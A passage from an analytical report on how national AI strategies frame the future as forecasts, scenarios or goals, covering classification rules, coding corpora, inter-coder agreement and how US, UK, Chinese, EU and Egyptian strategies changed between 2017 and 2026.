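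The predictive frame largely matches the predictive framing, the scenaric frame largely matches the exploratory one, and the normative framing divides into the planning and visionary frames. On this reading, the targets with deadlines that China set in 2017 are planning, and Macron's renaissance is visionary. The critical and transformative frames have no equivalent among the three questions, and national strategies probably seldom use them.

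The grid handles documents that combine framings better than the three boxes do, because it shows what different framings have in common. The boxes separate Canada's adoption target from its productivity forecast, but the grid puts them next to each other in the left-hand column because both depend on foreseeing how firms will use AI. If AI develops in a way that nobody expected, both may fail.

The grid also shows the inconsistency that Bareis and Katzenbach noticed. Writers who call AI inevitable start in the bottom left, where the future is largely knowable. They move to the middle column when they turn to hopes and fears, and to the top row when they call for leadership. They don't explain why they now treat the future as open when they first treated it as certain.

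When Minkkinen and colleagues applied the grid to security foresight in Finland, they found that the work typically moved in the other direction, from greater unpredictability towards more probabilistic methods. They coded public documents and interviews, placed each piece of work on the grid through discussion, and tested the result in a workshop with people who had taken part. None of the work fell clearly under the visionary, critical or transformative frames, possibly because security officials focus on preparedness.

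The grid was built for foresight work, as a way of making sense of cases, and it does not systematically measure which frame prevails. Applying it to single sentences in a strategy extends the method. The grid also fits one common kind of goal badly. "Change" here means a future clearly different from the present, so a government's promise to keep its lead in AI counts as little change and falls in the bottom row with the forecasts. The three questions classify that promise more sensibly, as a goal.

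Bareis objects to classifications like these for a different reason, arguing in his dissertation that terms such as "vision", "prediction" and "forecast" are inadequate without the concept of hype, by which he means an opportunistic way of capturing the future through bold promises. He is right that identifying a document's framing doesn't show whether it exaggerates. But exaggeration can occur in any framing, as an inflated forecast, a lurid scenario or a goal nobody expects to meet, so a reader can identify the framing first and judge the exaggeration separately.

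His military material raises a harder problem. He reports that governments at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons could not agree whether such weapons already existed or were still fiction. Readers cannot say how a government frames the future if they cannot tell whether it is discussing the future. Garibay Petersen et al. (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, come close to generalising the problem when they treat "AI" as a contested concept inseparable from its "future-inflected use".

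### Hard passages and how to decide them

Some passages are hard to classify under any scheme. The five in the table come from documents that Bareis and Katzenbach or Bucher and colleagues studied. The labels, grid positions and rules below are an interpretation, and nobody has tested whether two readers following the rules would agree.

| Passage | Framing | Place on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018: the administration "will ensure our great Nation remains the global leader" | Normative | None that fits well |
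| Germany, 2018: looking for parking "will soon become a thing of the past" | Predictive | Predictive |
| US defence department: "Failure to adopt AI will result in" weaker alliances and a lower standard of living | Predictive (what-if) | Predictive |
| Belgium: "we are at risk of falling behind" | Predictive (what-if) | Predictive |
| Macron, 2018: the revolution "is happening today" and "we have to choose" | Predictive, then normative | Predictive, then visionary |

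**"Will" as a promise.** A sentence with "will" is a forecast if it would mean the same when said by a foreign economist, and a promise if it would stop being a commitment. The German sentence about parking is a forecast because it describes what connected cars will do. The American sentence is a promise from the White House that the administration can break, but from the economist it would be a prediction about the administration.

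Malta's strategy says that an AI-powered learning system will help students get better results. Under the rule, introducing the system is a promise if the government intends to do it, but the better results are still a forecast.

A warning that the country will fall behind without AI is a what-if forecast with one branch left unstated. "Failure to adopt AI will result in" decline implies that adopting it will prevent decline. The Belgian warning works the same way, though "at risk" makes it less confident. Such a warning would count as exploratory only if the document described several futures and asked readers to prepare for each of them.

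Warnings usually serve a goal, and the defence department wanted its readers to avoid the future it described. A sentence's label should depend on what the writer claims in it, and a passage's label on how the writer uses that claim. The warning alone is therefore predictive, but the passage is normative because it combines the warning with a call to adopt AI.

When a sentence combines two framings, the simplest rule is to divide it and label each clause. Macron claimed that the revolution had begun and that people had to make decisions, and asking which claim was the real one doesn't help. Dividing the sentence also lets the reader check whether one claim supports the other. For example, the fact that a revolution is under way does not by itself show that the government should pay for part of it.

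Minkkinen and colleagues give an example of a scenario set with an obvious favourite. It comes from a draft of Russia's science and technology foresight for 2030, which is not an AI strategy, and they rely on other researchers' description of it. The draft had two scenarios, "technological adaptation" and "technological leap", which differed only slightly, and it set the leap as the target.

A set of scenarios with a clear favourite is still exploratory if anyone has to prepare for the others. Without its favourite, the Russian set would contain only a near copy of the target, so it is normative even though it is presented as scenarios. The British set of 2026 is exploratory because, although Augmented Growth is clearly the most attractive of its five scenarios, policy teams still have to check their plans against the other four.

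### How a forecast became Egypt's target

A further problem is that numbers can change meaning when they move from one document to another. PwC's press release *AI to contribute $320 billion USD to Middle East GDP by 2030* (2018) forecast that AI would contribute 7.7% of Egypt's GDP in 2030. In the second edition of Egypt's AI strategy, the first of the "strategic goals" is that by 2030 "the ICT sector can contribute to Egypt's GDP by 7.7%" (ICT stands for information and communications technology). A footnote to the goal cites the PwC press release as its source.

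PwC's forecast became a goal, and AI's contribution to the whole economy became the contribution of one sector, which leaves out gains from AI in other sectors. If a farmer harvests more wheat because an AI system detects a crop disease early, PwC's measure would include the gain, but in the national accounts it would appear under agriculture, not ICT.

Later reports differ on what the 7.7% figure means. The OECD's *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), an entry in its policy database, lists it as a target for the ICT sector. In Ahram Online's *Egypt targets 7.7% AI contribution to GDP by 2030* (2025), the communications minister gives it as the target for AI's share of GDP. Two months after the minister's speech, MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Projects AI to Contribute 7.7% of National GDP by 2030* (2025) described it as a forecast based on "national projections". This was the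 figure's original meaning, but the forecast now seemed to come from the Egyptian government.

The rule for a borrowed number is to label it by its use in the document that borrows it, then trace its source and check that it still measures the same thing. The Egyptian government lists the 7.7% among its goals, so the framing is normative, although "can contribute" is weak wording for a goal. If the minister's version is the intended one, the target is also oddly modest. PwC wrote that AI's impact could be larger if governments in the region kept pushing innovation and adoption, so Egypt would be aiming for roughly what PwC expected without an extra push.

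Two more of the strategy's six goals have footnotes to outside sources, one to the International Monetary Fund and the other to the polling company Ipsos. The first goal is that AI tools would benefit 26% of the workforce, a group the government describes as marginal. The second is that 36% of the public will have access to AI products within five years. The Ipsos goal begins "As AI technology develops", which suggests a forecast of what will happen anyway.

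The remaining goals are 30,000 AI specialists, more than 250 AI companies and 6,000 research publications a year. They have no footnotes, and a ministry can pay for or support these things directly, so they look much more like goals that the government chose. But the first is still worded like a prediction, since the number of specialists "is expected to" reach 30,000. Officials reporting on the strategy in 2030 can count specialists and companies, but they will have to decide what the 7.7% refers to before they can measure it.

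## Collections of strategy texts and how they are coded

Labelling single passages, such as the one containing Egypt's 7.7% figure, shows how the framings work but not how common each one is. To measure that, researchers need to code a corpus (a defined collection of documents), which means assigning its passages to categories by written rules, called a codebook. Several teams have coded national AI strategies for goals, principles, themes, emotions or foresight methods. No published study appears to have coded them as predictive, exploratory or normative, so nobody knows what share of the average strategy consists of forecasts, or whether most governments describe alternative futures.

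### The OECD's database

The largest collection is the OECD's Policy Navigator. In 2026 it held 2,297 initiatives and 1,091 documents from more than 80 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*. Most are not strategies. The Navigator's front page lists Canada's 2026 strategy alongside software that marks Turkish exam answers, a municipal ordinance from Escobar in Argentina and an advisory group in Canberra.

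The OECD's *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), the database's entry on itself, shows that staff record each initiative's category and type, whether it is active, the year it began and whether it is binding. No field concerns the future. A researcher can find Peru's tool for collecting news for its 2030 geopolitical scenarios, because its description mentions foresight, but cannot retrieve every strategy that describes more than one future.

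Growth in the database is also a poor measure of how fast governments are acting. The Navigator had just over 1,300 initiatives when the OECD introduced it. Some of the growth since then must reflect better reporting, because governments submit entries voluntarily and OECD staff searched for missing ones before releasing the toolkit.

### What Faveri and Bhasin counted

The study by Faveri and Bhasin is the best source for systematic coding of whole strategies. They developed their codebook from the strategies, then reread each one and copied the supporting words into a spreadsheet whenever a code applied. Finally, they scored each code as 1 (present) or 0 (absent) for the whole document. The table lists their main counts and what each suggests about framing. The last column is an interpretation, since they did not code framings.

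| Code | Strategies, out of 74 | What it suggests about framing |
|---|---|---|
| Support national AI research | 71 | Nothing, since research funding fits any expected future |
| Ethical AI use | 68 | Nothing, since a principle applies in every future |
| Build capacity | 61 | Normative |
| Become an AI leader | 59 | Normative |
| Focus on legislation and regulation | Fewer than 30 | Nothing |
| Encourage public consultation | Fewer than 30 | Nothing directly, though it bears on whose preferred future it is |

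On this reading, at least four in five strategies contain a normative passage. The table gives no comparable minimum for prediction or exploration because the codebook has no code for forecasts or scenarios.

It is unclear how many governments the 74 documents represent. Faveri and Bhasin counted an updated strategy as a separate document, so a country could appear twice. But of 95 countries, they could not obtain the strategies of 10, and the strategies of another 11 were not in English, which leaves 74 countries, one for each document. Their appendix, however, marks the texts of 20 countries as non-English. If the appendix is right, about nine of the 74 documents are updates, and the 59 leadership goals may come from fewer than 59 governments.

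The language rule also excludes more countries from some regions than from others. Six of the 20 it excludes are Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, including Argentina, Chile and Colombia. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge that they may have missed goals or principles that appear only in non-English texts.

Changes over time are also hard to measure. Eighteen of the 74 strategies appeared in 2019 and only three in 2017, so almost any code peaks in 2019 if a researcher counts documents. Percentages would be misleading for the early years, when one document can move the figure by 33 points. The mix of countries publishing strategies also changes. More than half of the strategies newly adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, so a change in the average text may only mean that different governments were writing.

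Faveri and Bhasin report no measure of agreement between coders. The copied wording partly makes up for this, because anyone with the spreadsheet could check a coding decision against the text.

### Eight themes in 56 countries

*How countries write their AI futures* (Antoine and Chalmers, LSE Business Review, May 2026) scores the latest strategy from each of 56 countries on eight themes. It uses x.Machina, a governance database that Antoine and Chalmers co-founded. Two of the themes, ethics and regulation, concern how to govern AI, and the other six are growth, innovation, data, climate, the workforce and public services. The scoring does not depend on particular keywords, so two strategies can get similar scores without using the same words.

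Antoine and Chalmers built two measures from the eight scores. One compares language about ethics and regulation with language about growth and innovation. The other is how much a text stresses delivery, including public services and data infrastructure. They then grouped the countries by all their scores and got four clusters, which do not match the familiar American, European and Chinese models. The United States is in a cluster with Bangladesh and Brazil, China with India and Japan, and Germany with Saudi Arabia.

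The first measure is a balance between two kinds of language, so a strategy full of both can get the same score as one with hardly any of either. The clusters help distinguish these cases, since one of them groups five countries, including Finland and the United Arab Emirates, whose strategies touch only lightly on every theme.

None of the themes concerns how a government treats the future, despite the article's title. For example, a forecast that clerks will lose their jobs would presumably raise the workforce score about as much as a promise that clerks will keep their jobs.

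Other studies of strategy texts share this gap. Denford and colleagues, in *The quest for national AI success across the globe*, compared 34 countries on six aspects, such as data management and the industries each government wants to support. *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence* combined human reading of 31 strategies with topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to occur together. Van Noordt and colleagues sorted the plans in 26 European strategies by policy instrument. Researchers have also coded much larger collections, mostly of other documents. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, matched more than 950 laws, standards and other texts to lists of AI risks, economic sectors and actors.

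### Ambition and readiness in eleven Arab countries

In *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries*, a study for the Arab Monetary Fund, Bendob (2026) used software to search the strategies of eleven countries for terms connected to the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index. The index covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Bendob then compared each country's emphasis on these areas with its score, and found that the less prepared countries were more ambitious.

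With only eleven countries, one or two unusual documents could produce that pattern. Emphasis is also an uncertain sign of ambition. A ministry may write at length about digital infrastructure because it plans to build it, because it expects private firms to build it, or because it fears being left without it. Coding how each document frames infrastructure would separate these cases and might change the finding.

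### Which document speaks for a country?

The collections differ on which countries have a strategy. Antoine and Chalmers include New Zealand, Moldova and Malawi, which Faveri and Bhasin do not list as having a published strategy. Bendob includes Morocco, whose strategy Faveri and Bhasin list as in progress. Some of these differences may come from strategies being published later and others from a looser definition, especially in Bendob, whose introduction also counts digital strategies with a part on AI.

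Even where researchers agree that a country has a strategy, they may read different texts. For France, Bareis and Katzenbach included Macron's speech, while Tjondronegoro used Villani's report, which is 154 pages long and full of recommendations. A coder would probably find a vision in the speech and many proposed measures in the report, and both results would be recorded as "France". Similarly, Antoine and Chalmers used the United States' 2025 action plan, and they say that the country's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put it elsewhere on their map.

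A study of framings needs to set its rule for choosing documents before anyone reads them. One reasonable rule is to take the text that the government calls its strategy, and to code speeches, advisory reports and implementation plans separately. This rule would still leave awkward cases, since some governments, including Finland's, have issued two complementary strategies.

### The nearest existing codes

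The codebook behind *The Stories We Govern By* comes closest to coding how a text frames the future. It includes questions about what future society the text describes and whether it presents AI's development as inevitable or open to human choice. The answers would help to separate normative from predictive passages. But the study applied the questions to organisations that try to influence the debate about AI, not to national strategies, and to whole texts rather than single passages.

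*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) codes which foresight methods, such as scenarios and expert panels, appear in 20 strategies. These methods don't determine how a strategy frames the future. Officials can hold a scenario workshop and then publish a strategy with a single expected future, or describe several futures without using any formal method.

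Faveri and Bhasin have two codes for governments that plan to "anticipate and address" changes in the labour market or society. These codes can capture prediction as well as exploration, because a ministry may be anticipating a single change that it has forecast. Bucher and colleagues coded passages that express fear of falling behind, hope or a responsibility to act. Such passages often contain a what-if forecast, so they would be useful examples for training coders, although an emotion can accompany any of the three framings.

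### Dividing a strategy into passages

The procedure below is a proposal that borrows from these studies where they help. The coder first needs a unit of text smaller than a whole document. If Faveri and Bhasin had coded framings as present or absent, almost every strategy would probably have scored 1 for both predictive and normative, because one forecast in an introduction is enough to count as predictive.

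Coding a text by paragraph or by sentence can give very different results. If a ministry writes a paragraph with one forecast followed by five targets, a coder who labels paragraphs records one normative unit and no prediction. A coder who labels sentences records five normative units and one predictive unit, so a sixth of the units are predictive. Long lists of measures raise the normative share when each sentence counts as a unit.

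The sentence is probably the better unit for coding, as long as the coder reads the surrounding paragraph before choosing a label. Sentences that combine framings can be divided by clause, following the rules for mixed passages. Researchers should fix the divisions before coding starts, since two coders may otherwise disagree about where a passage ends rather than what it means. Software can do most of the dividing. The OECD compared nine ways of splitting policy documents for its toolkit and chose one that cuts at sentence and paragraph boundaries.

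Many sentences make no claim about the future, such as those describing last year's research budget. Coders need a label for these sentences. They should also report agreement on the framings separately, because easy agreement on hundreds of sentences about the past would inflate the overall score.

### Cues beyond "will" and "could"

Counting modal verbs (will, could, should and so on) would be quick, but officials often write about the future without them, and "will" can introduce either a forecast or a promise. The coder can look for other signs:

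- **Predictive:** a named forecaster, a growth rate, or verbs such as "expect" and "project".
- **Exploratory:** two or more outcomes that exclude each other, a statement that something depends on an unknown factor, or a date for reviewing the plan in the light of events.
- **Normative:** a target year, a budget, a responsible ministry, or words such as "ambition" and "roadmap".

None of these settles the matter alone. A year can belong to a forecast or a target, as the confusion over Egypt's 7.7% shows.

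Some framings are only implied. Bucher and colleagues quote the German strategy's statement that the division of labour between people and machines "must be re-negotiated". The need to renegotiate implies that AI will change the division, though the sentence contains no forecast. The codebook needs a rule on whether such assumptions count. It is safer to code only what the writers state and record assumptions in a separate column, because two readers may find different assumptions in the same sentence.

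The next sentence in the German text, that technology "is to support human beings and ease their burden", counts as a principle under the test for telling goals from principles, because no official could ever declare it achieved. It would therefore get no framing label, although it is worded like a goal and a search for phrases of intention would pick it up.

### What translation changes

Chinese verbs have no tenses, and the word *jiāng*, which often marks the future, can introduce a plan or an expectation. An English translator who writes "will" may keep the ambiguity, while one who writes "aims to" or "is expected to" has in effect already coded the sentence. The German *soll* poses a similar problem for translators. It can become "is to", "should" or "will", and "should" may make a firm target sound like advice.

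Machine translation adds another kind of error. Bucher and colleagues translated the strategies of Cyprus, France, Italy and Latvia with online tools, and two of them checked every translation. The only problem they found was that the software had turned the Greek abbreviation for AI into "TN" throughout the Cypriot text. A careful reader would soon notice this, but a program that collected only sentences containing "AI" would have skipped much of the document.

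Leaving out foreign-language texts avoids translation problems but makes the corpus less representative. A better approach is to have someone fluent in the language code a sample of passages in the original while a colleague codes the same passages in English. If only two passages in a hundred get different labels, translation hardly matters, but if 20 do, any difference between Chinese and British strategies of less than 20 percentage points could come from the translation.

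### Measuring agreement between two coders

Suppose that two coders each label the same 100 passages, all of which concern the future. The numbers are invented.

| | Second coder: predictive | Second coder: exploratory | Second coder: normative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: predictive** | 20 | 3 | 5 | 28 |
| **First coder: exploratory** | 1 | 10 | 3 | 14 |
| **First coder: normative** | 5 | 3 | 50 | 58 |
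| **Total** | 26 | 16 | 58 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 10 + 50 = 80 passages. Coders who labelled at random but with the same label frequencies would also agree fairly often, because both choose "normative" more than half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

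For each category, the chance that both coders pick it is the product of their two shares:

- Predictive: 0.28 × 0.26 = 0.073
- Exploratory: 0.14 × 0.16 = 0.022
- Normative: 0.58 × 0.58 = 0.336

These add up to about 0.43, the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most possible beyond chance. Here that is (0.80 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43), or about 0.65. Azin and Zandhessami cite a common minimum of 0.7 and reached 0.78 for identifying the parts of a strategy and 0.72 for scoring how well the parts fitted together.

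The coders in the example agreed on 80 passages and would need to agree on 83 to reach 0.7 with the same totals. The table shows that half of their 20 disagreements are between predictive and normative, as one would expect if they read "will" differently. They should discuss those passages, rewrite the rule and then code a fresh set, since agreement on the old passages would show only that they remember the discussion.

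A single kappa can also hide a category that the coders applied inconsistently. They agreed on only 10 of the 20 passages that at least one of them called exploratory, compared with 50 of 66 for normative passages. A finding that 15% of strategy passages were exploratory would therefore rely on the least consistently applied label, which probably also marks the rarest framing in national strategies.

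Kappa also depends on the mix of texts. If two coders each labelled 90 of 100 passages normative and 5 as each of the other two types, they would agree on about 81 or 82 passages by chance. Agreement on 80 would then give a kappa slightly below zero. Strategies that consist almost entirely of goals could therefore produce a poor kappa even with sensible coders, so researchers should publish the full table of the coders' labels as well as kappa.

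### Letting language models do the coding

Coding by hand is slow. The strategies that Bucher and colleagues studied average about 49 pages, so 74 strategies of that length would total about 3,600 pages. If each page contained five passages about the future and each passage took a minute to code, one coder would need about 300 hours, and calculating kappa requires two coders.

Researchers already use language models to classify governance documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses them to sort laws, standards and other documents by the risks they cover. In the OECD's toolkit, one model labels documents by policy priority, three models judge whether a document is a good example of a given policy, and OECD analysts review flagged cases.

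Several models are less independent than several people from different backgrounds. All three of the OECD's judges are OpenAI models, so they may well share mistakes, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges. A model's framing labels should be compared with those of human coders on passages that nobody used to write the instructions. The model is good enough if its kappa with each person is about as high as the kappa between the people, both for each framing and overall.

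The model should also quote the words that decided its label, as Faveri and Bhasin did by hand. Researchers can then see whether it relied on the text or on what it had learned elsewhere about the country. Removing country names from some passages and coding them again would also test this, since a model may have learned to associate China with targets and so label a Chinese forecast as a target.

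Consistent errors distort results more than random ones. If a model codes 80 passages, 20 of them forecasts and 60 of them goals, and misclassifies one goal in five as a forecast, it would count 32 forecasts, and the measured predictive share would rise from 25% to 40%. If the error rate were the same every year, a comparison over time might still show the right direction. But if recent strategies contain more promises worded with "will", the results would show a rise in forecasting that never happened. To catch this, human coders need to label a random sample from each period and language group, then use the error rates to correct the totals.

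## How the framing changed between 2017 and 2026

There is no corpus of national AI strategies coded for how they frame the future, so the best way to see change is to compare an earlier and a later document from the same government. This shows how that government's wording changed, but not what the average strategy looked like in either year. The labels below are an interpretation.

There are three plausible accounts. Governments may have written mostly about goals throughout. They may have begun to explore alternative futures after 2022, when ChatGPT showed how quickly AI could change, but kept that work in separate reports. Or talk of a race towards a single future may have returned in 2025 and 2026. More than one account could be true, because they concern different parts of what governments publish.

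### From keeping a lead to winning a race

In February 2019 President Trump signed *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019), the executive order that launched the American AI Initiative. It contains two forecasts, neither with a number or a date: AI "promises to drive growth", and it "will affect the missions of nearly all executive departments and agencies". The aim was to "sustain and enhance" a lead the United States already had, and each of the five guiding principles begins "The United States must". Trump left almost no questions about AI itself open. The closest the order comes to uncertainty is a request that officials look into "opportunities for and challenges to" American leadership in technical standards.

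The order gave officials 90, 120 or 180 days to produce various memoranda, plans and reports, so anyone could check whether the documents were late, but it gave no date or measure for leadership.

The tone is quite different in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump's advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks signed with Marco Rubio in July 2025. They wrote that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They forecast that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards", and that an American victory "will usher in a new golden age". Both forecasts are conditional, and the plan gives no evidence or degree of confidence for either.

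The Action Plan compares the AI race to the space race, which had a finish everyone could see, but it doesn't set an equally clear finish for AI. "The largest AI ecosystem" could refer to companies, chips, users or revenue. Trump's opening statement calls for the country to "achieve and maintain" dominance, which restates the older aim of staying ahead and would mean defending the lead every year.

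The advisers left open who will win, writing that the opportunity is "ours to seize, or to lose". This resembles the pairs of hopes and fears that Bucher and colleagues found in European strategies. The advisers don't describe a future in which the United States wins but the golden age doesn't come, or one in which several countries share the benefits.

The later chapter on workers includes some exploration. The introduction promises that AI will improve Americans' lives "by complementing their work—not replacing it". Five pages later, the advisers recommend a research hub at the Department of Labor that would "conduct scenario planning for a range of potential AI impact levels". They also want money to rapidly retrain people who lose their jobs to AI. Similar passages appear in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a plain-text copy from an archive at Georgetown University. The advisers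 admit that the behaviour of any given AI system can be hard to predict, and that future breakthroughs "may" transform the field as much as language models did.

The advisers therefore planned for outcomes that their introduction rules out. A researcher who coded only the introduction would find forecasts and goals but miss the small amount of exploration in the measures, which appears where officials have to decide what to do next.

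CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* judged that the Action Plan focused more on near-term actions than on long-term vision, and noted that it adopted many suggestions from the more than 10,000 people and organisations that responded to a public request. The plan is presented as a "roadmap to victory", but most of its recommended actions have a lead agency and no date. The tasks set in 2019 had dates, so the Action Plan is harder to check in this respect.

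The next major text, released by the White House in March 2026, was shorter still. Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) describes it as a four-page framework with 27 recommendations in seven policy areas. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), it was meant to encourage innovation, promote American dominance in AI and override certain state laws. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* contrasts it with earlier White House documents because it calls for legislation from Congress. A list of requests to lawmakers is almost by definition normative, since each item describes a law that ought to exist. The main open question is whether Congress will agree, which is more about politics than AI.

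### A forecast inside a name

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another order, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) introduced as the start of "the Era of Super Intelligence". It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". It sets no date for the switch and doesn't require changes to older documents, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The order defines the new term using the existing legal definition of AI, and gives the President's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress. Dickey, a lawyer writing for a privacy professionals' association, also found in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions stay the same for now.

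Superintelligence ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order applies the term to software that agencies already use to sort their mail. Unlike a dated forecast, the new name sets no date by which it could be proved wrong. Trump defended the change by calling the new term "much more accurate", but added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be "a little bit careful".

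The name "Super Intelligence" gets no framing label, because the rule is to code only what writers state. But a program that collects sentences containing "AI" will miss much of what American officials write after September 2026, just as it would have missed much of the machine-translated Cypriot strategy. A sentence such as "Super Intelligence will change clerical work" could also now be a forecast about present-day software or about a system that nobody has built. Some agencies still wrote "AI" in December, Giella reports, so the government will use both names for a while.

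On the same day, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #83*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The commitments are normative because they are promises, but the companies made them. Committing to safety practices also implies that something could go wrong, so the accord presents the future as a little less certain than its name suggests.

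### Britain's bet and China's new targets

In September 2021 the British government published a ten-year plan to make the country a "global AI superpower". It forecast that AI would become mainstream in much of the economy. It also said it took seriously the long-term risk of a general AI whose aims did not match people's, and the unforeseeable changes such an AI would bring, but it did not describe any of those changes or prepare for them separately.

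Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the next plan, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, at ministers' request, and the government adopted it. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026), a Clingendael study for the Dutch foreign ministry, treats the plan as the UK's foundational AI strategy and describes it as heavily focused on investment. One of its aims was to increase the computing power that the state provides for AI research twentyfold by 2030. An auditor can check whether that target has been met, which wasn't possible with the earlier goal of being a "superpower".

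Clifford justified the spending by considering two futures. If AI progress slows, Britain still gains from using today's systems and from better infrastructure and skills. If progress continues, only countries that are home to leading AI companies will have a say in what happens. He called this an "asymmetric bet". It is arguably the clearest exploratory argument in any of the strategies compared here, because he tests one policy against two futures and finds that it does acceptably well in both.

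Clifford's argument is weaker than it looks, though, because it leaves out the futures in which the bet loses. Britain could build the infrastructure and find that the leading companies settle elsewhere, or progress could slow so much that the computing power stands idle, like the fictional national computing centre in Slow Burn. The bet is asymmetric only if such losses are small, and nobody can judge that from two futures that both favour spending.

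In its 2017 plan, China's State Council set dated targets for the size of the country's AI industry and aimed for world leadership by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 also sets dated targets, but for the use of AI. New kinds of smart devices and AI agents are to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and by 2035 China is to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society".

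The later policy contains hardly any forecasts that can be separated from its goals. The State Council did leave one question open by telling officials to assess the risks that AI applications pose to employment. It had gone further in 2017, when it included a passage on the uncertainties of AI that mentioned jobs, law and social ethics. Both documents are normative, but the older one is, if anything, slightly more exploratory. Progress toward the new targets will be hard to measure because officials must first decide who counts as a user of an AI agent, much as they had to decide which firms belonged to the core AI industry.

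### The European Union and Egypt

The European Commission and the member states agreed a Coordinated Plan on AI in December 2018. It aimed to make Europe the leading region for advanced, ethical and secure AI, and to raise public and private investment to €20 billion a year during the 2020s. Faveri and Bhasin treat the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 as the successor to the 2018 plan. The 2025 plan focuses on computing power. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and build several "gigafactories", very large centres for training AI models.

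Commission leaders told the public in 2025 that the global race for AI was far from over. The Americans had used race language because they feared losing a lead, while the Europeans needed to believe that they could still catch the leaders. The 2018 aim of being ethical, which counts as a principle attached to a goal under the earlier test, remains in the later plan alongside the gigafactories. Neither plan sets out alternative futures for how AI might develop.

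Egypt, a lower-middle-income country, named areas of work in the 2021 edition of its AI strategy and set numerical goals in the edition for 2025 to 2030. An election cannot explain this change, because the same president was in office for both editions. The new goals are easier to check, at least on paper, although the first of them began as a PwC forecast.

The Egyptian government acknowledged that large models had changed the AI industry since the first edition of its strategy. It put a national foundation model at the centre of its new vision, which commits it to the path AI seemed to be on in 2025. It did not say what it would do if the industry changed again. The commitment may be a good one, but on this reading the rise of large models made the strategy more up to date without making it more exploratory.

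### Did goals dominate throughout?

In all of these pairs, the aims are the most developed part of both documents. Faveri and Bhasin's counts are consistent with this, since they found the goals of leading in AI and building national capacity in every year from 2017 to 2025. Evidence against this account would be a period in which forecasts or alternative futures took up more passages than goals, or a strategy whose goals depended on events, for example "if AI agents do half of clerical work by 2028, we will shorten the working week; if not, we will expand training".

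Goals almost certainly did dominate, but partly by definition, since a document that set no goals would not count as a national strategy. The claim is informative only if it is about the share of each strategy given to goals, and nobody has measured that. Comparing countries' earlier and later strategies also suggests that the goals themselves changed, from broad ambitions such as "superpower" towards targets for computing power and AI use. The United States is the exception, having moved from one unmeasurable aim to another.

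### Did exploration grow outside the strategies?

There is decent evidence that governments explore possible futures in reports separate from their strategies. The two British scenario sets, the OECD's trajectories and Clingendael's futures for the Netherlands all date from 2023 or later, and none of the strategies above contains anything similar in scope. The best evidence comes from Britain, where the Government Office for Science had already written its first five scenarios when Clifford's plan appeared but did not make them public until three months later.

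Clifford's bet and the American labour hub count against the claim that exploration stayed out of strategies altogether. Both are short, however. The bet is one argument in a plan with 50 recommendations, and the hub would do its scenario planning later, in its own reports. The hub still fits the account rather well, because the strategy assigns the exploration to a separate body.

The timing is harder to defend. Finnish security officials were doing foresight work before 2019, when Minkkinen and colleagues studied it, so governments knew the methods well before ChatGPT. The number of exercises about AI may have grown after 2022, or governments may only have published more of them. A researcher searching in 2024 would have found no British set of scenarios, although one existed. Older exercises also become harder to find as ministries reorganise their websites, which makes any recent increase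 look larger than it was. Settling the question would require asking governments for their unpublished exercises from 2017 to 2022, and a substantial number of AI scenarios from those years would refute the account.

### Did the race return?

US texts, including the Action Plan, fit this account best. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order Trump signed in December 2025, opens with the forecast that American leadership in AI "will promote" national security and "dominance across many domains". Neither "race" nor "dominance" appears in the 2019 order. By June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) stated that the United States "continues to lead the world".

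There is little evidence that race talk faded after the early strategies, so it is questionable to say that it has returned. Rivalry was common in the early documents, including China's 2017 plan, Russia's 2019 strategy and many European strategies from 2017 to 2020. President Biden's 2023 order emphasised safeguards and coordination across government, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan*, but one order from one country does not establish a trend.

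Faveri and Bhasin found the goal of becoming an AI leader in every year, but national security appeared as a goal only occasionally. If rivalry had faded after 2020 and then returned, one would expect the leadership goal to disappear for a few years and the national security goal to become common in 2025. This is only a rough test, because their codes record only whether a goal is present, and they suggest that governments may deal with national security in separate documents, as Canada does with AI in its defence industrial strategy.

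China and Egypt count against the account more directly, because their 2025 documents aim mainly at using AI at home. China can reach 90% use of AI agents, and Egypt can train 30,000 specialists, whatever their rivals do. China may want widespread use in order to win, but if we treat every domestic goal as a hidden race goal, no document could count against the account.

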